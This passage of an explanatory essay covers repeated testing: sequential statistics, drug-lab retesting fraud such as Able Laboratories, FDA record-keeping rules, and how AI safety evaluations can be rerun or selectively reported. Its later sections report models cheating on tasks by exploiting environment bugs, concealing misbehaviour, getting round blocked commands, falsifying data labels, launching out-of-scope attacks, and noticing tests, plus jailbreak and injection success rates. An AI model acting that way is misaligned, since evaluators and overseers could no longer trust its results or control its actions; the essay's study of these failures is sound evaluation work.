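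A failure in this test leads to more trials, as it does in testing into compliance, but here the failure stays in the score, and the firm has calculated its effect on the score before the first trial. The firm must choose the two reliabilities and the two limits in advance and count every trial in order. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average when the product's true reliability is either of the two chosen. The test can take much longer if the true reliability is between the two.

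### Methods that stay valid whenever testing stops

If the firm drops the lower limit, it can keep testing for as long as it likes. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, note that Wald's test without that limit is an example of anytime-valid testing, in which the guaranteed false-positive rate still holds no matter when the researcher stops.

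*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* explains an e-value, the measure of evidence in these methods, in the usual way, as a gambler's winnings in a game that is fair if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the product is only 95 percent reliable, and the gambler starts with one dollar and bets that it is more reliable than that. A success turns each dollar into $1.042 and a failure turns it into 20 cents. If the product really is 95 percent reliable, the average return on a dollar is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2, which is exactly a dollar (before rounding), so the game is fair. In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved an inequality which implies that such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, however long the game lasts. If the product is less than 95 percent reliable, the odds are against the gambler and the chance is no higher.

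The firm can therefore look at the score after every trial, stop when its budget runs out, and resume a month later, but it can't open a new account. The ordinary success-run test is also a game of this kind, in which the gambler bets everything on each trial. Each success multiplies the money by 1/0.95, so 59 successes turn one dollar into $20.62, but a single failure loses it all. A firm that restarts the series after a failure is playing again with a new dollar, and if it reports only the series that passed, it leaves out the money it lost.

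Anytime-valid methods do not need a stopping rule fixed in advance, but the firm must set each bet before seeing that trial's result. It may use earlier results to choose the bet. The bets must be fair or unfavourable for every product that ought to fail, and the firm must count every bet. Brannath and Fischer show that these methods are formally equivalent to the adaptive designs that clinical researchers have used for more than 30 years. Those designs let researchers change the size of a trial's second stage after seeing the first, as long as they specified beforehand how much false-positive risk each first-stage result leaves for the second.

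The flexibility can make a test less likely to pass a good product within a given number of trials, though Ramdas and colleagues say this depends on the problem. In this example, a product without failures needs 73 trials instead of 59. Whether the flexibility is worth the 14 extra trials depends on how likely the firm is to want to continue after a failure. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses methods of this kind to test AI systems because ordinary confidence intervals may fail when an evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop.

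### Attempts that share a cause

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes the attempts are independent, but repeated tests often are not. Retests of the same powder share any mistake in how the analyst took or ground the sample, and tests on the same instrument share its calibration.

Suppose again that the tablets contain 89 percent and that single readings have a standard deviation of one point, but half of the variance comes from a source common to all the tests. The chance of at least one pass in seven tests falls from 70 percent to about 48 percent. If all of the variance is shared, every test gives the same reading and the chance stays at 16 percent however often the firm retests.

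Shared error between readings makes retesting less dangerous, but it also makes averaging all the readings less useful. The average of the seven readings wrongly passes the batch 0.4 percent of the time if they are independent, but about 9 percent of the time if they share half of their variance. A shared error can also favour the product. If a faulty reference standard makes every reading two points too high, the 89 percent batch passes 84 percent of the time on the first test, and further tests against the same standard will not reveal the fault.

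The trials in a success run can also share causes. Suppose a product fails 5 percent of the time because everything made on one day in twenty is defective. A firm that takes all 59 units from a single day's production will pass this product 95 percent of the time instead of 4.8 percent. To lower that chance to 4.8 percent, it would need units from 59 different days. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) treats related observations similarly, updating the evidence once per group instead of once per row of data.

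Rerunning a test may add no information. A computer program that always gives the same output for the same input will get the same result on an identical test every time, so 59 passes are no more informative than one. If a supposedly identical rerun of such a program turns a failure into a pass, something about the program or the test must have changed, and the evaluator needs to find out what before relying on either result. AI models often vary their answers to the same prompt, so repeating it can be informative. But *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that beyond about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, further samples reduced the uncertainty less and less. Taking more samples also reveals little about prompts the test left out.

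## Laboratory records that keep failing results visible

All the methods that keep repeated testing valid, from a fixed number of retests to a running score, require a complete count of the tests. Suppose an analyst runs four assays that fail and a fifth that passes, then discards the four failing results. The remaining file looks like that of a batch that passed the first time, so a reviewer has no reason to ask for an investigation. A reviewer who believes the firm tests each batch only once will also underestimate how many weak batches it releases. Rules on laboratory records are meant to ensure that a discarded failure leaves a trace.

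### How Able Laboratories hid its failures

Barr's later procedure at least kept the failing reading in the average. Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in Cranbury, New Jersey, removed such readings altogether. Four FDA investigators inspected the firm between May 2 and July 1, 2005, and FDA (2005) listed their observations in a Form 483. When a sample failed, staff routinely took another sample, injected the solution again or reprocessed the data, and then reported a passing result. The investigators found no investigations of these failures. They did find the original results in Able's electronic files, including these:

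| Product and test | Original result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Atenolol tablet, dissolution after 3 months | 30.9% | 102.8% |
| Nitroglycerin tablets, assay | 75.8% | 101.5% |
| Propoxyphene and acetaminophen, powder blend | 238.5% | 103.2% |
| Diphenoxylate and atropine tablets, assay after 21 months | 78.4% | 90.4% |

The last row comes from a set of three related batches, each tested twice. All six original readings were between 75.8 and 78.7 percent, below the lower limit of 80, and Able reported about 90 for each. Six low readings so close together suggest that the tablets had weakened in storage, or perhaps that a faulty reference standard had affected every test, but Able did not find out which.

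Analysts and supervisors used several methods to replace failing results. They swapped vials, changed the software's data-processing settings, and cut and pasted chromatograms (the traces a chromatograph produces). They also altered the sample weights entered in the calculations. An assay reports the measured amount of drug as a percentage of the amount the weighed powder should contain, so entering a smaller weight raises the result. For one batch, an analyst changed the weight until a result of 89.9 percent became 95.9 percent, which would take a reduction of about 6 percent in the entered weight.

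Able had sensible written procedures. One required staff to document the number of retests before starting them, and another required staff to issue numbered notebooks and keep a log of them. But in the retests that the investigators examined, nobody had documented the number, and the notebook log had large unexplained gaps.

Able also misled FDA by leaving out failing results, which helped it drop a test that had produced many of them. In March 2004, Able asked for permission to stop testing whether the powder blend for its propoxyphene tablets was uniform. It submitted only passing results for at least 12 batches that had also produced failures, including the batch whose blend sample had read 238.5 percent. FDA approved the request that September.

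Accounts differ on how the fraud came to light. *Shashikant C. Shah* (2007), a notice from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, states that Able discovered the faulty testing in May 2005. McDowall (2025), in *Able Laboratories Fraud Case*, says instead that a whistleblower prompted the inspection, though both accounts could be true. McDowall, a specialist in chromatography records, adds that Able had passed several earlier inspections because the inspectors read its paper records, which appeared adequate. The electronic system kept a change log that nobody could turn off, but Able's quality unit had not reviewed it.

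Able stopped production, recalled all 3,184 of its batches and withdrew at least five drug applications. Its shares lost 75 percent of their value in one day, and it declared bankruptcy that July. The SEC alleged that Shah, the vice president in charge of quality, had made $909,000 by selling shares while knowing that Able was concealing its testing problems from FDA. He and three supervisory chemists pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy in March 2007, and according to McDowall he went to prison for 18 months.

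The conspiracy lasted from about 1999 until May 2005, according to the debarment orders in the Federal Register (2012). The orders barred Shah and others for five years from working for companies with drug applications. Shah directed false notebook entries for a lithium product that FDA approved in 2003. Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007) reports that former employees described a "secret project" to forge laboratory data, directed from the highest levels of the company.

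### Records that leave a gap when a result is missing

*Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (December 2018) contains FDA's most detailed advice on these abuses. The guidance is not binding, but it explains how FDA applies the binding regulations.

Laboratories must keep complete data, so they cannot file only the results they like. Complete data includes properly invalidated results, so that the quality unit can check the justification. FDA also wants laboratories to save the data from each injection as soon as it finishes, instead of waiting until the end of a series. They must also be able to account for incomplete and aborted injections. Otherwise an analyst could see a bad result forming, stop the run and start again. For the same reason, analysts may not write readings on scrap paper and later copy them into a notebook.

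Reprocessing allows a subtler evasion because the analyst can change the result without retesting. A chromatogram shows a peak for each ingredient, and the peak's area above a baseline indicates how much of that ingredient is present. Moving the baseline makes the peak larger or smaller. A laboratory that reprocesses a chromatogram must follow a written procedure and keep every version of the result. A reviewer needs the electronic original, not just a printout of the final version, to see what results other processing choices would have given.

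Written procedures approved before testing stop an analyst from choosing rules to suit the result. Numbered forms and bound notebooks make it harder to discard a paper record unnoticed. If a laboratory issues 50 forms and gets 49 back, somebody has to account for the missing one. A spoiled form stays in the record with a written reason for its replacement.

For computer records, the equivalent protection is an audit trail, a secure, time-stamped log of each time someone creates, changes or deletes a record. For a chromatography run, it should include the user's name, the time, the processing settings and the details of any reprocessing. An analyst then can't replace a failing result with a passing one without leaving a record. But the log is useful only if somebody reads it, and FDA wants the people who review the data to review the audit trail too. If the regulations require them to review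 the data before the batch is released, they must also review the audit trail before then.

Users must not be able to alter the log or the clock. At Fareva Amboise, a French company, employees could change system dates without restriction, according to ECA Academy's *FDA Warning Letter Due to Inadequate Controls over Data Deletion*. Readings in the cleanest production area had repeatedly exceeded their action limits, but the firm could not produce the original printouts. It had retested and kept only the favorable results. An outside vendor had also deleted all existing electronic data during a calibration, and there was no backup.

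FDA advises firms to give administrator rights, including the power to alter files and settings, to people who are not responsible for the data. Each user also needs an individual login, because a shared one makes it impossible to tell who deleted a file. Missouri Analytical Laboratories, which invalidated failing results after repeat tests passed, had not clearly assigned its accounts to individuals. According to *Testing into Compliance*, an inspector found 36 deleted electronic records there and relevant printouts in the trash.

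### Trial injections and the failure that never becomes official

Analysts have good reason to check that a chromatograph is working before they use it. The accepted check, called a system suitability test, is to inject a standard solution several times and see whether the readings agree. Some laboratories have instead injected a sample from the batch they were about to test and called the injection a "trial", "test" or "equilibration" run.

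Restrictions on retesting normally begin with an OOS result. If the laboratory treats the first injection as a trial, a failing result is not officially OOS, so the laboratory does not investigate it or count the next injection as a retest. An analyst who dislikes the trial result can prepare the sample again before running the official test. FDA calls this a way of "disguising testing into compliance".

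If readings for the earlier batch at 89 percent vary only because of how the analyst prepares the sample, an analyst who secretly tries up to seven preparations still has a 70 percent chance of finding one that passes. Injecting that solution again for the official test will give almost the same reading, so the record will show a single passing test. A strict limit on retests would not prevent this.

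FDA allows a laboratory to use a real sample for a suitability test only if the sample is a properly characterized standard from a different batch and the laboratory has a written procedure for using it. The result then cannot help the analyst predict whether the batch under test will pass.

FDA's *Ava Inc* (2026) describes an October 2025 inspection of a drug maker in Willowbrook, Illinois. Investigators found chromatograms from a position in the instrument that an analyst said was for trial injections. One trial injection of an unfinished topical solution had given a result above the upper limit (the public copy of the letter omits the figures). The analyst ran a second trial, then repeated the injection from a different position and got a passing result. Ava reported the passing result but neither reported nor investigated the out-of-specification results from the trials. The laboratory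 notebook had no record of how the analyst had prepared the samples that failed.

In another test, the trial and the repeat both passed, and Ava reported the more favourable result. The product met its limit either way, but a firm that always reports the better of two readings makes its process look better than it is and gets less warning when the product drifts towards the limit.

Ava replied that the operator had broken company procedure by not recording the trial injection or telling a supervisor. But Ava's written procedure for one type of chromatograph required a trial injection "only for information purposes" and excluded it from the raw data, so an analyst who followed it would have left the result out. Ava had removed the requirement for trial injections on the other type in 2022, but analysts kept running them.

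Ava's staff also shared a username and password for one type of chromatograph, analysts had administrator rights that let them delete data, and investigators found deleted test sequences in a computer's recycle bin. The firm had no written procedure for reviewing audit trails. FDA declared its drugs adulterated and told it to have an independent reviewer examine five years of trial injections and check whether the affected batches were still on the market. FDA also asked for interviews with current and former employees, and for annual outside audits for at least two years.

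In July 2026, FDA published a warning letter citing Shimoga Chemicals, an Indian manufacturer, for multiple sample injections it had not documented, according to *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations, informed consent failure* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

### Reviewers and records outside the laboratory

A second person must check laboratory records, and the quality unit must review and approve all production and control records before the firm releases a batch. That unit is separate from production so that a manager who needs to ship the batch does not decide whether a failure counts. The reviewer also needs some independence from the laboratory. Ava's procedure required quality assurance staff to be separate from quality control, which does the testing, but quality control had been giving final approval since at least 2023. Ava said high staff turnover was the likely reason.

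Organizational separation would not have helped at Able, where the head of quality took part in the fraud. Reporting results to outsiders offers some protection even then, because the firm can't control the outsiders' copy. A customer's records contradicted the contract laboratory's claim of only two investigations in two years. FDA told the laboratory to explain the discrepancy and reminded it to inform customers of every OOS result.

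Firms must also report some failures to FDA. If a distributed batch of a drug with an approved application fails its specifications, the firm must send the agency a field alert within three working days of learning this. This leaves little time to keep retesting in private while patients take the drug. FDA listed eight batches that had failed tests during storage for which Able sent no alert, and the firm had no procedure for sending one.

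### FDA's rejection of device testing data

Device makers often pay outside laboratories to test their products, then submit the results to FDA. Bloomberg Law's *FDA's Device Center Rejects Data From Two Facilities in China* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the agency refused data from two such laboratories, Mid-Link in Tianjin and SDWH in Suzhou. FDA had found falsified or otherwise invalid data, some of it copied from other studies, and said it would reject all study data from both laboratories until they adequately addressed its concerns.

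This offence differs from repeating a test until it passes, but both leave a sponsor (the company applying to sell the device) with a clean report that it cannot trust. FDA had grounds to suspect Mid-Link's data because a study on pigs contained implausible bleeding assessments and weight gains, according to FDA Law Blog's *Medical Device Notification Warns of Continued Data Integrity Concerns*. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) quotes FDA telling Mid-Link that the agency had "no reason to believe that any data that you have produced are reliable".

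FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* now lists a third laboratory, CCIC Huatongwei in Suzhou. Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (2026) dates the accompanying notice to June 25, 2026. In it, FDA says that unreliable data from outside laboratories have increased and have prevented it from authorizing some devices. The agency tells sponsors to verify all test results independently before submitting them. Sponsors need the underlying data to do this, because they can't tell from the final report alone whether the results are genuine.

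### What good records cannot prevent

An audit trail records only what people do on the computer. If an analyst puts tablets from a good batch into a vial labelled with the number of a bad one, the instrument will record a passing result. Able's staff substituted vials, and the electronic files alone might not have exposed this if they had not also contained the original failures.

Missing data can also have an innocent cause. At Ava, the audit trail of an infrared instrument showed no activity for eight days in September 2025, although the usage log recorded drug tests on it during that period. An analyst said the system often crashed. A crash can leave the same gap as a deletion, so a firm that deleted data can blame a crash, and a firm with unreliable equipment cannot easily prove that it deleted nothing.

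Analysts who want to avoid failing results also adapt to the rules. McDowall describes analysts who check the results of one or two injections and then abort the run, or who blame an instrument failure and start again. Others who dislike their sample results reprocess the reference standard so that it fails, because the rules bar them from using data from a run with a failed standard.

A complete record is little help if the firm changes the test itself. The Texas Attorney General sued Pfizer and Tris Pharma in 2023, alleging that Tris had altered its testing method for years so that Quillivant XR, a medicine for children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, would pass (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues Pfizer and Tris Pharma*). The companies settled for $41.5 million and denied all wrongdoing (eNCA, *Pfizer, Tris Pharma settle for $41.5m in Texas ADHD drug case*).

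FDA cannot watch every laboratory continuously. Clarkston Consulting (2014) quoted Karen Takahashi, a senior policy adviser at the agency, as saying that between inspections "we trust you to do the right thing". Even regular visits can miss fraud. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* describes the case of Cetero Research, a Houston drug research firm that one FDA agent had routinely inspected many times over about ten years. He returned in 2010 to investigate a former employee's allegation of data tampering, and the next year FDA announced that years of the firm's studies were potentially worthless. Employees see what happens between inspections, so protecting those who speak up may matter as much as any software. FDA requires firms to formally investigate internal tips about falsified records, and it invites people to report concerns directly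 to the agency.

Heavy penalties can discourage concealment or encourage it, depending on what they punish. Suppose that rejecting a batch costs a firm $500,000, and that being caught concealing the failure would cost it $20 million. On cost alone, the firm gains by concealing the failure if the chance of being caught is below 2.5 percent. Doubling the cost of an honest failure raises that threshold to 5 percent, while doubling the penalty for concealment instead lowers it to 1.25 percent. Penalties should therefore fall on hiding a failure, and reporting one should cost the firm as little as safety allows.

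McDowall writes that Able's managers told staff every batch would pass or they would be fired. An analyst under that threat risks immediate dismissal for reporting a failure but might never be punished for hiding one. Once a firm has hidden many failures, it also has a strong reason to keep hiding them, because admitting them could mean recalling everything it has sold.

It is much clearer that the safeguards help expose misconduct than that they reduce it. Able's electronic files contained the failures that were missing from its notebooks, and Ava's chromatograms revealed its trial injections, but in both cases the misconduct had already happened. McDowall believes that many companies, particularly larger ones, have closed the gaps in their controls, while unethical ones have merely become subtler. This is an expert's opinion, and he does not compare rates of misconduct before and after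 firms adopted the safeguards.

FDA's enforcement record can't settle the question either. The agency wrote in 2018 that it had increasingly found data integrity violations in recent years, but it had also changed its inspections. McDowall reports that after the Able case, FDA added a data integrity audit to its programme for inspections before drug approval and trained its inspectors for it. Inspectors who start reading electronic files will find violations they used to miss, so citations could rise even while misconduct falls.

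## Rerunning AI safety tests after a failure

An AI developer can repeat a failed safety test far more easily than a drug firm can repeat an assay, because it can run the same prompts through the model as often as it likes without preparing a physical sample. The developer also keeps the records and decides which runs count.

Suppose a developer will release a model only if at most 1 percent of its responses to 500 test prompts are harmful. The model gives eight harmful responses, or 1.6 percent, and fails. Most of what a drug firm might find or do after a bad assay has a counterpart here:

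| Drug testing | AI safety testing |
|---|---|
| Batch | Model version |
| Specification | Safety threshold |
| Laboratory error | Broken test environment or wrong grader |
| Retest | New random samples on the same prompts |
| Resample | New prompts of the same kind |
| Reprocessing (rework) | Further training |

Because a model's answers vary, rerunning a test with new random samples can turn a failure into a pass. If the limit is 1 percent harmful responses, a run of 500 passes with five or fewer. A model whose true rate is 1.5 percent will pass such a run about 24 percent of the time, assuming its responses are independent. If the developer allows up to three runs and reports the first pass, the model has a 56 percent chance of passing, and with up to five runs the chance is about 75 percent. If the developer instead pooled three runs and applied the limit to all 1,500 responses, the model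 would pass only about 6 percent of the time.

Rerunning an AI evaluation after an unwanted result therefore carries the same risk as retesting, and counting every run reduces that risk in the same way. The comparison is weaker in other respects.

### Wrong graders and broken environments

Automated graders sometimes make many mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, which measures capability rather than safety, is a set of 500 programming problems. In each one, a model must fix a reported fault in real software, and automated tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 82 of the 138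 problems (59.4 percent).

In one problem, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. About a third of the audited problems had tests that were too narrow in this way. Nearly a fifth had tests that checked for features that weren't in the description.

These documented errors plausibly caused the failures, and FDA wants this kind of evidence before a firm invalidates a result. Removing the flawed problems could greatly change a score. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, or about 404 of the 500 problems. If a model with that score had solved none of the 82 flawed problems, removing them would raise its score to about 97 percent. The real increase would probably be smaller, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

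The engineers examined only problems that a model often failed, so they would have missed any tests that accept wrong answers to the other 362 problems. The same one-sided scrutiny distorts drug testing. But after the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers stop too, rather than using the audit to raise its own scores.

If only the grader is wrong, the developer doesn't need to rerun the model. It can correct the grader and apply it to all the saved responses, including those that passed. If it also generates new responses, it can't tell whether a pass came from the corrected grader or from luck in the new responses. An analyst can sometimes reinject the same solution, but a saved response is more reliable because it doesn't decay or run out.

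A broken environment is different because the fault may have changed what the model did, so a rerun may be the only way to get a valid score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model, contains a correction that may have involved such a fault. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of performance and safety in answering health questions, because of a "misconfiguration". A dated note discloses the change but does not describe the fault, and the table contains only the new scores, so an outsider cannot judge whether the correction was justified or how much it helped the model.

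A fault in the test environment also does not excuse everything the model did. Suppose a developer tests a model on a hacking problem in a system that should have no internet access, but someone has left a connection open. If the model uses it to attack an outside company, the score on the hacking problem is invalid, but the attack may be the most important finding of the test. This differs from a drug laboratory, where an invalid test provides no evidence about the tablets.

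METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, faced a related problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

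| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Discarding the cheating attempts was not neutral, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so METR did not have to choose a rule after seeing the results. It still published the figures under the alternative rules, and it did not call any of them a robust measurement.

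This was also a capability test, but it was relevant to safety because METR was considering whether the model could fully automate AI research, which OpenAI treats as a critical risk. A low score on a test of a dangerous capability is reassuring, so counting cheating as failure makes the model look safer. A company advertising the model's skill would prefer to count it as success. METR concluded that the model was below OpenAI's critical threshold, but it based this on other benchmark scores and the general trend in AI progress, not on the 11.3-hour figure. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

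The cheating is evidence about safety however METR scores it. METR listed it among the model's undesirable tendencies, along with concealing misbehaviour. A developer that removed such runs from a capability score would still have to keep them in the safety record.

### Harmful responses that a clean rerun cannot cancel

An assay reading of 89 percent may be wrong, and further readings can help to show that. But a harmful response that the grader has judged correctly is itself the behavior being tested for, so harmless responses afterwards can't show that it was an error. The closest parallel in the Barr case is the aspirin with codeine, which Judge Wolin ordered recalled over one weak tablet out of 60.

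The usual defence of rerunning a failed test is that many safety thresholds are limits on rates. If the limit is 1 percent, one harmful response in 500 is not a failure, and more samples give a better estimate of the rate as long as the earlier ones stay in the count. Small tests can also miss rare behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, according to OpenAI. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would miss the behaviour 84 percent of the time. Apollo used 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was enough because that model falsified labels in 36 of them.

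The reply works for harms that are limited each time they occur, but much less well for an action that could be catastrophic on its own, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer may reasonably decide that a single confirmed instance fails the model. The test is then a success-run test, and restarting it after a failure would defeat its purpose. A clean result would also be weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that takes the forbidden action in 0.4 percent of runs has a 13 percent chance of completing 500 runs without doing so.

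Some safety tests use repetition to make passing harder instead of easier. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker gets a fixed number of attempts at a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. The formula for false passes applies here too, with k as the number of attempts and p as the attacker's chance of success in each one.

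The security firm Gray Swan gave attackers up to 15 attempts at planting malicious instructions in material that a model would read during a task. It estimated that at least one attempt would succeed in 8.5 percent of scenarios with Astra and 27.0 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. This measure is realistic because real attackers can also try again. Reporting only the model's best result in 15 attempts would reveal almost nothing about its security.

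### Changing the prompts

A drug firm needs evidence that its original sample was unrepresentative before it takes a new one. The equivalent for an AI developer would be evidence that the original prompts misrepresented how people will use the model. Unlike new tablets from the same batch, new prompts can also change what the test measures.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on difficult simulated hacking problems in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was in bounds, Astra took malicious actions outside the scope of the task in 60 of 499 runs. These included supply-chain attacks, which plant harmful code in software that other people rely on. When AISI edited the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Other AI models simulated the results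 of Astra's actions, so it did no real damage.

The rate fell from 12 percent to 0.4 percent. OpenAI published both figures, and both may be accurate. If a developer had blamed the first result on ambiguous instructions, rewritten them and reported only the second result, its model would have looked 30 times safer. The rewritten instructions have some merit, because a well-run company would include such a rule. But the lower figure applies only to users who think to write one. To check the original finding, the evaluator would need new problems that also did not mention the internet.

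Models can also recognize that they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6 percent of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model either way. Unlike a tablet, which contains the same amount of drug in the laboratory as in a patient's hand, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. If an evaluator changes the prompts after a failure and the model then fails less often, the new prompts might represent ordinary use better, or they might look more like a test. The evaluator needs some way to distinguish these explanations.

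### Retraining on a failed test

A developer that accepts a failure can train the model further, much as a drug firm can reprocess a weak batch. A later pass then does not contradict the earlier failure. But it is hard to make weak tablets pass a sound assay without correcting the amount of drug in them, whereas training can make a model pass a test without changing its behaviour much elsewhere. A model trained on the eight prompts that drew harmful responses may learn to refuse those prompts and still comply with slightly different ones.

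OpenAI's SWE-bench audit found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training. For certain tasks, every frontier model it examined could reproduce either the original human fix or exact details of the problem description. On one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. This exposure could have been accidental, because the problems came from public code that many developers use for training, but a developer that deliberately trained on a failed safety test would have less excuse.

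The best protection is to retest the model with tests that played no part in its training. OpenAI built two of Astra's alignment tests after it had finished training the model. One measures whether a model tries to get round a block after a second AI model has stopped an unsafe command. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5 percent of runs and Astra in none. In the other test, the obstacle is a warning or an access restriction. Sol looked for a way round it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent.

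OpenAI's evidence on jailbreaks is harder to interpret. Astra refused 97.3 percent of a set of high-risk biology prompts, compared with 5.8 percent for Sol. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which is a sensible check. But the published figure combines both halves, so readers cannot tell whether Astra did worse on the unfamiliar one. OpenAI also acknowledges that it designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, which exaggerates the gap between Sol and Astra.

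A test stops being new once a developer has seen how a model fails it and has trained the next version to do better. The test has then influenced the training, even if none of its prompts entered the training data. OpenAI searched for jailbreaks and found some that made Astra help develop software exploits. The company added protections and says it is still testing them against new and adapted attacks. Repeating the old attacks would show only that the protections stop those attacks.

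METR is also concerned that a model might learn through training to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. It was somewhat reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly obvious and OpenAI had reported them. METR says it could become more worried if later models show far fewer faults, because those models may have learned to evade detection. It adds that evaluators cannot rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

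### Choosing among model versions

A drug firm tests a batch that it has already made and cannot easily replace. An AI developer, by contrast, saves many slightly different snapshots of a model during training and can test several before deciding which to release. It can therefore benefit from a lucky result without ever repeating a test on the same version.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines how this works on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. The site let a small group of companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered multiple variants in the real Arena and found that a developer could gain an advantage even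 when the variants were identical or nearly identical.

The Arena measures user preference rather than safety, but the same arithmetic applies to a safety test. Suppose a developer has ten snapshots, each of which gives harmful responses 1.5 percent of the time. If the developer tests each one once on 500 prompts, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one will meet the 1 percent limit. A rule against retesting the same model would not apply, because each snapshot is tested only once.

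Developers can reasonably test several snapshots, since one of them may really be safer. But they should not treat the score that got a snapshot selected as an unbiased estimate of its safety. They should test the chosen snapshot again on new prompts, base their decision on the new result, and report how many snapshots they tried.

The developer also has to decide whether to test the model with its safeguards in place. In simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorized transaction, in 18.8 percent of tests. When OpenAI gave the model a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rate fell to 8.0 percent. For Astra, it fell from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. If a model fails without a safeguard, the developer can fairly retest it with one, provided every user will have that safeguard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1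 describes them as one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards, so a pass for Fable, the more restricted form, would not cover Mythos.

Outside evaluators may not see the final version of a model. Apollo had three days to test what OpenAI called a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. As with a batch tested shortly before the last manufacturing step, the results are useful only if little changes afterward.

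### What developers disclose about their safety tests

OpenAI's system card for Astra records some repeated tests. On September 22, the company reported results from "slightly updated" versions of five alignment tests and kept the original results in the main text, so readers can compare the two. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command 5 percent of the time in the original test and 7.3 percent in the updated one. In a test of whether models would attack a decoy system outside their assigned task, its rate rose from 55.4 to 59.6 percent. Astra made no such attempts in either version of either test. OpenAI does not explain what it changed in the updated versions.

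The card's log also records that OpenAI removed a comparison chart on September 9 "to reduce confusion". The current card does not show what the chart contained. Anthropic keeps similar logs. One entry in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 corrects a capability score from 70.7 to 70.6 percent.

In one set of biology tests on Astra, OpenAI reported whichever result was closest to the danger threshold, the reverse of selective reporting. Two of these results came from a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. A later model, GPT-6 Sol, scored 79.2 percent on another biology test, just below the threshold of 80. A result this close could tempt a developer to stop testing. OpenAI still treated the model as having high biological capability, and it had exceeded the thresholds on two other tests.

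Less information is available about how many chances a model gets. The alignment section of Astra's card does not state how many snapshots OpenAI put through the main tests or how many times it ran each test before publishing. OpenAI also requires models of Astra's class to pass a "blocking" alignment evaluation before its staff can use them, but its *Safety overview* (2026), which mentions the requirement, gives no pass mark and no limit on repeats. If a developer could keep submitting new snapshots until one passed, the requirement would be much weaker than the word "blocking" suggests.

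Developers can also change the threshold, as ABS Corporation did with its upper assay limit. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of doing something similar with its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold was whether a model could significantly help people who wanted to make such weapons. According to Mowshowitz, it is now whether a model could substitute for scarce, world-leading experts, which is a harder bar to reach. He objects that Anthropic describes the change as a clarification in the system card but as a revision in its safety policy.

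If he is right, Anthropic weakened the threshold and described the change badly. But this does not show that a model had crossed the old threshold, or that Anthropic changed the wording because of a test result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model.

None of these disclosures documents a developer rerunning a failed safety test until it passed and then disregarding the failure. The clearest examples of selection or rescoring changing a result come from METR, SWE-bench and Chatbot Arena, and all involve tests of capability or user preference. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence about how often developers misuse safety tests, because developers choose which results to publish in system cards and could omit failed runs without readers being able to tell.

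### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

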